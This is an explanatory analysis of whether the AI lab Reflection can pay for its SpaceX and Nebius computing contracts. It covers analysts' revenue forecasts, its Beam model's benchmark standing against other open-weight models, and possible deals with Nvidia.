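The analysts who follow Reflection mostly doubt that its income can cover its costs. FutureSearch expects the company's income at the end of 2027 to equal 3 to 4% of the bill for its largest computing contract. Sacra and Turing Post both question whether Reflection can pay for frontier training out of sales, though neither gives a revenue forecast. The more hopeful case depends on a much better model, a few large government contracts or more money from Nvidia.

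### The computing bill

Reflection rents the chips it trains on. On June 22, 2026, it agreed to buy capacity at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, puts the price at $150 million a month through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion in total. In July the cloud company Nebius agreed to sell Reflection about $1 billion of additional capacity. Together the two contracts could cost about $7.3 billion, excluding the salaries of Reflection's roughly 230 staff. That is about $2.7 billion more than the company has reportedly raised in total.

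Reflection does not have to pay the full amount, because either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Turing Post (2026). Those three months are over, so Reflection could now leave at a cost of about $450 million. SpaceX develops its own AI models, and if it ended the agreement to take the chips back, Reflection would have three months to find others.

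If Reflection keeps both contracts and has no other expenses, the $4.6 billion it has raised would cover its payments to Nebius and two years of payments to SpaceX, and last until the middle of 2028. In practice the money will run out sooner, because Reflection has been paying for staff and research since 2024.

Most of this capacity is for Beam's successors. Beam's two main training runs took about 11 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, they would have cost about $45 million, less than a third of one monthly payment to SpaceX, though experiments and failed runs would add to that. FutureSearch describes Beam as a quick preview trained on relatively modest computing power. Reflection could save a lot of money by giving SpaceX notice, but it would lose the computing power it needs to train a better model.

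### What FutureSearch expects Reflection to earn

FutureSearch has published a summary and a more detailed version of its forecast for Reflection's annualized run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) in December 2027.

| | Summary | Detailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | $5 million | $5 million (10th percentile) |
| 25th percentile | Not given | $20 million |
| Median | $60 million | $75 million |
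| 75th percentile | Not given | $200 million |
| High end | $380 million | $500 million (90th percentile) |
| Median as a share of the $1.8 billion yearly SpaceX bill | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| High end as a share of that bill | 21% | 28% |

FutureSearch does not explain why the two forecasts differ. The detailed one is probably later, because it mentions Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November and uses newer benchmark scores. FutureSearch lowered its median from $85 million to $75 million to allow for the risk that a larger company absorbs Reflection. The gap between the medians is small compared with the width of either range. At the lower median, Reflection would take in $5 million in December 2027 and owe SpaceX $150 million for that month.

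FutureSearch thinks Asimov, Reflection's code-comprehension agent, is the most predictable source of income. A hundred customers with 30 users each, at $20,000 per user, would bring in $60 million a year. Covering the SpaceX bill would take 90,000 users, or 3,000 customers of that size. FutureSearch thinks Reflection would struggle to go far beyond the first hundred because the closed labs compete for the same buyers. Reaching even the first hundred would take some effort. In March, Turing Post found that Asimov's sign-up page led to a waiting list that nobody could join.

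FutureSearch expects little revenue from metered access to Beam. It cites surveys in which the leading models from outside the frontier labs together account for less than 5% of spending on language model APIs.

The upper end of the range depends on government contracts and on reselling computing power. A single government deal could add more than $100 million to the run rate, but some of that might go to hardware suppliers. Resale revenue could also go to suppliers, so high revenue would not prove that the plan works. If Reflection sublet a third of its SpaceX capacity at cost, for example, it would report $600 million a year in revenue, more than FutureSearch's 90th percentile, but would still need $1.2 billion a year to pay for the rest.

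### How other labs compare

Mistral, a French lab that also releases open-weight models and sells to companies and governments, had annualized revenue of about $312 million two and a half years after it started, according to FutureSearch. Reflection reached that age in September 2026 without having disclosed any revenue. Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to enterprises, also reached hundreds of millions of dollars on a similar timescale. FutureSearch expects Reflection to follow Mistral's path, but notes that Mistral and Cohere launched earlier and with more competitive models. Mistral's $312 million would have covered only 17% of Reflection's SpaceX bill.

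The leading closed labs earn far more than Reflection. According to Turing Post, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a revenue run rate above $2.5 billion by March 2026. That would cover Reflection's SpaceX bill with $700 million left over. Since Reflection moved from coding tools to base models, its costs have been closer to a frontier lab's, but it doesn't have comparable revenue to help cover them.

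### Beam's standing

In Reflection's own tests, Beam looks competitive but not the best. Constantin reported that Beam scored 80.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Beam scored 80.9 and Inkling, an open model from the American startup Thinking Machines, 77.6. Reflection called Beam competitive with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on coding and agent tasks. It also said Beam matched GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computation, but described this as an approximate comparison, not a measured cost.

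Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and places Beam much lower. The table shows some of the open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' late-November comparison, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, which used version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 46 | 38.2 |
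| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 35 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 33 | 14.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 32 | 30.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 31 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 26 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 20 | 29.3 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501 billion | 18 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 120 billion | 14 | 4.4 |

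Part of the contrast comes from timing, because Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the first Inkling, and the table includes newer models from the same three families. But Beam also trails Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has about a nineteenth as many parameters.

FutureSearch's summary gives Beam a score of 30 because it used an older version of the index. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, recorded version 4.3.2 on October 24 and version 5.0 on November 1. The new version uses different tests, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which led the open models with 46 on the old scale, has 30 on the new one. Beam's drop from 30 to 17.7, which Artificial Analysis rounds to 18, does not mean that the model got worse. Even on the old scale, it ranked only tenth among open-weight models.

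The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It puts Beam at a slight disadvantage because Beam cannot read images. In a test on long professional PDFs, worth 5% of the total, models that accept images are given the pages, while the others get only the extracted text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An insurer using Beam to process scanned claims forms would face the same limitation.

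The last column of the table supports Reflection's claim about efficiency. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, only two OpenAI models, both on low settings, took less time per task than Beam. Beam's speed is partly due to fast hosting, since its hosts produce about 295 tokens a second and GLM-5.3's about 66. Multiplying time by speed gives roughly 34,000 tokens per task for Beam and 119,000 for GLM-5.3. That is 3.5 times as many, close to the ratio Reflection gave for the older GLM-5.2. However, GLM-5.3 also got much more of the work right, and some of its extra tokens presumably helped.

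### Why a weaker model hurts a business built on services

Low token use saves money only if the model succeeds often enough. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the number of attempts needed. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with Beam and 30 cents with a stronger rival that succeeds three times in four. The rival then costs 40 cents per completed task. Beam costs 20 cents per completed task if it succeeds half the time, but the same 40 cents if it succeeds only a quarter of the time. PitchBook adds that failures tend to repeat in practice, because a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again. The customer also has to pay someone to catch the failures. Beam should therefore do best on large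 volumes of fairly easy work whose results are cheap to check.

Support and customisation depend on the model too, because a customer usually chooses a model before it pays anyone to adapt it. If the insurer from the earlier example chose GLM-5.3, Reflection's private knowledge of Beam would be of little use, and any competent consultancy could do the tuning. Fine-tuning could improve Beam's results on claims files, but the same work on a stronger model would probably produce a better system. Reflection can't count on buyers who refuse Chinese models either, because Inkling 2 Small is American, similar in size to Beam and well ahead of it on the index.

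Antonoglou made a similar point when Turing Post asked why even supporters of open source use closed models in their daily work. "People don't use something that's not as powerful. Why would they?" he said. He was arguing that someone should build a stronger open model, but Beam is not yet as powerful as the closed models.

### How the plan could still work

The market Reflection wants to serve may be very large. Turing Post cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure will reach $80 billion in 2026. The consultancy McKinsey expects sovereignty requirements to influence $500 billion to $600 billion of AI spending by 2030. Reflection would need less than 0.4% of McKinsey's total to bring in $1.8 billion a year. But Turing Post expects most of the money to go first to infrastructure, cloud services and deployment, and thinks Reflection can realistically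 aim for a share of the smaller amount spent on models and software.

Large government contracts could bring in money quickly, though FutureSearch warns that they could also fall through. The Korean data centre is the biggest prospect, but Shinsegae aims to start construction before 2030 and the SpaceX payments run through 2029, so Reflection may not earn fees for operating the site until the SpaceX contract has ended. It could charge for design and engineering sooner. Turing Post warns that government sales are slow and uneven, and that a company relying mainly on them could become a research arm of the US government.

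A stronger model would help with every kind of customer, and Reflection now has far more computing power than it used for Beam. FutureSearch cites a report by The Information that a larger version is due in early 2027. Even so, FutureSearch gives Reflection only an 8% chance (11% in its summary) of having the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index at any moment before 2028. The estimate would be lower if first place didn't change hands every month or two, since even a brief lead would count. China has also drafted export controls on the weights of its best models, which could slow the competition. But DeepSeek recently raised about $16 billion and says it will keep its models open.

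Reflection does not need the best open model to sell services, though. A model that matched the best American ones might be enough for a bank or ministry that wants an American supplier, and building one is easier than beating Moonshot.

Sacra raised its doubts before Beam came out, when investors valued Reflection at $8 billion. It thought the company might lack the capital for several years of competitive training. It also noted that Asimov runs inside customers' accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell their own coding assistants. Reflection has since raised more money but has also committed to much higher spending, so Sacra's concern about capital still applies.

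Turing Post's main criticism, from March, was that every serious competitor had a way to pay for its models besides raising more from investors. The closed labs had products, and the Chinese labs had large domestic platforms and access to the stock market. Reflection was asking people to believe that open weights could catch up with closed models, that reinforcement learning would be decisive, that governments and enterprises would finance frontier training, and that a startup could neglect its products in the meantime. In a later update, Turing Post accepted that Beam had settled whether Reflection would ship a model, but did not think it showed that the company could beat its rivals or build a sustainable business.

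### The talks with Nvidia

Open models help sell Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has a reason to support Reflection even if Reflection never makes a profit. The Information reported that in August 2025 Huang met one of the founders in California and encouraged the company to move from coding tools to open models.

On October 10, 2026, five days after Reflection unveiled Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. The newspaper said the two could agree within weeks, but the talks were at an early stage and might fail. According to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026), Bloomberg's source mentioned only a larger investment or a supply of computing power, and said the companies had not settled any terms. 卜 suggested in *黄仁勋要“亲自下场”？* that Nvidia wanted to fill a gap in its range, because its Nemotron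 family lacks a model as large as the frontier labs'.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. FutureSearch calls the resignation unexplained and counts it as a further uncertainty for Reflection's finances, which makes sense because Huang was closely involved. In late November, Turing Post still described the talks as "not a completed deal".

More investment would change the plan least. Reflection would stay independent and could keep training for longer. If Nvidia supplied computing power directly, Reflection might also be able to drop the SpaceX contract. But it would depend more on Nvidia, which already sells it chips, owns part of it and publishes competing models.

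An acqui-hire, in which Nvidia would hire the staff and license the technology, would probably end Reflection's plan to earn money as an independent business, because the people who know how to build Beam would leave. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025. It reportedly paid $20 billion for a licence and hired Groq's chief executive and other leaders, while Groq kept its cloud business. The remaining company was worth $3.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is in talks with the Korean inference chip designer Rebellions*. The Financial Times said an acqui-hire would probably avoid a long regulatory review, but that may be getting harder, as the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to escape antitrust scrutiny.

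Buying Reflection outright at its last reported valuation would cost Nvidia $27.5 billion, more than twice the $12.9 billion it agreed to pay for Hugging Face in September. Nvidia could then pay for training out of its chip sales and use the free models to sell more chips. Beam would remain free under its existing licence, and customers might get better-funded successors, though perhaps under Nvidia's name. Reflection would no longer need income from services to cover the cost of its models, so the purchase would not show whether an independent company can survive on that income.
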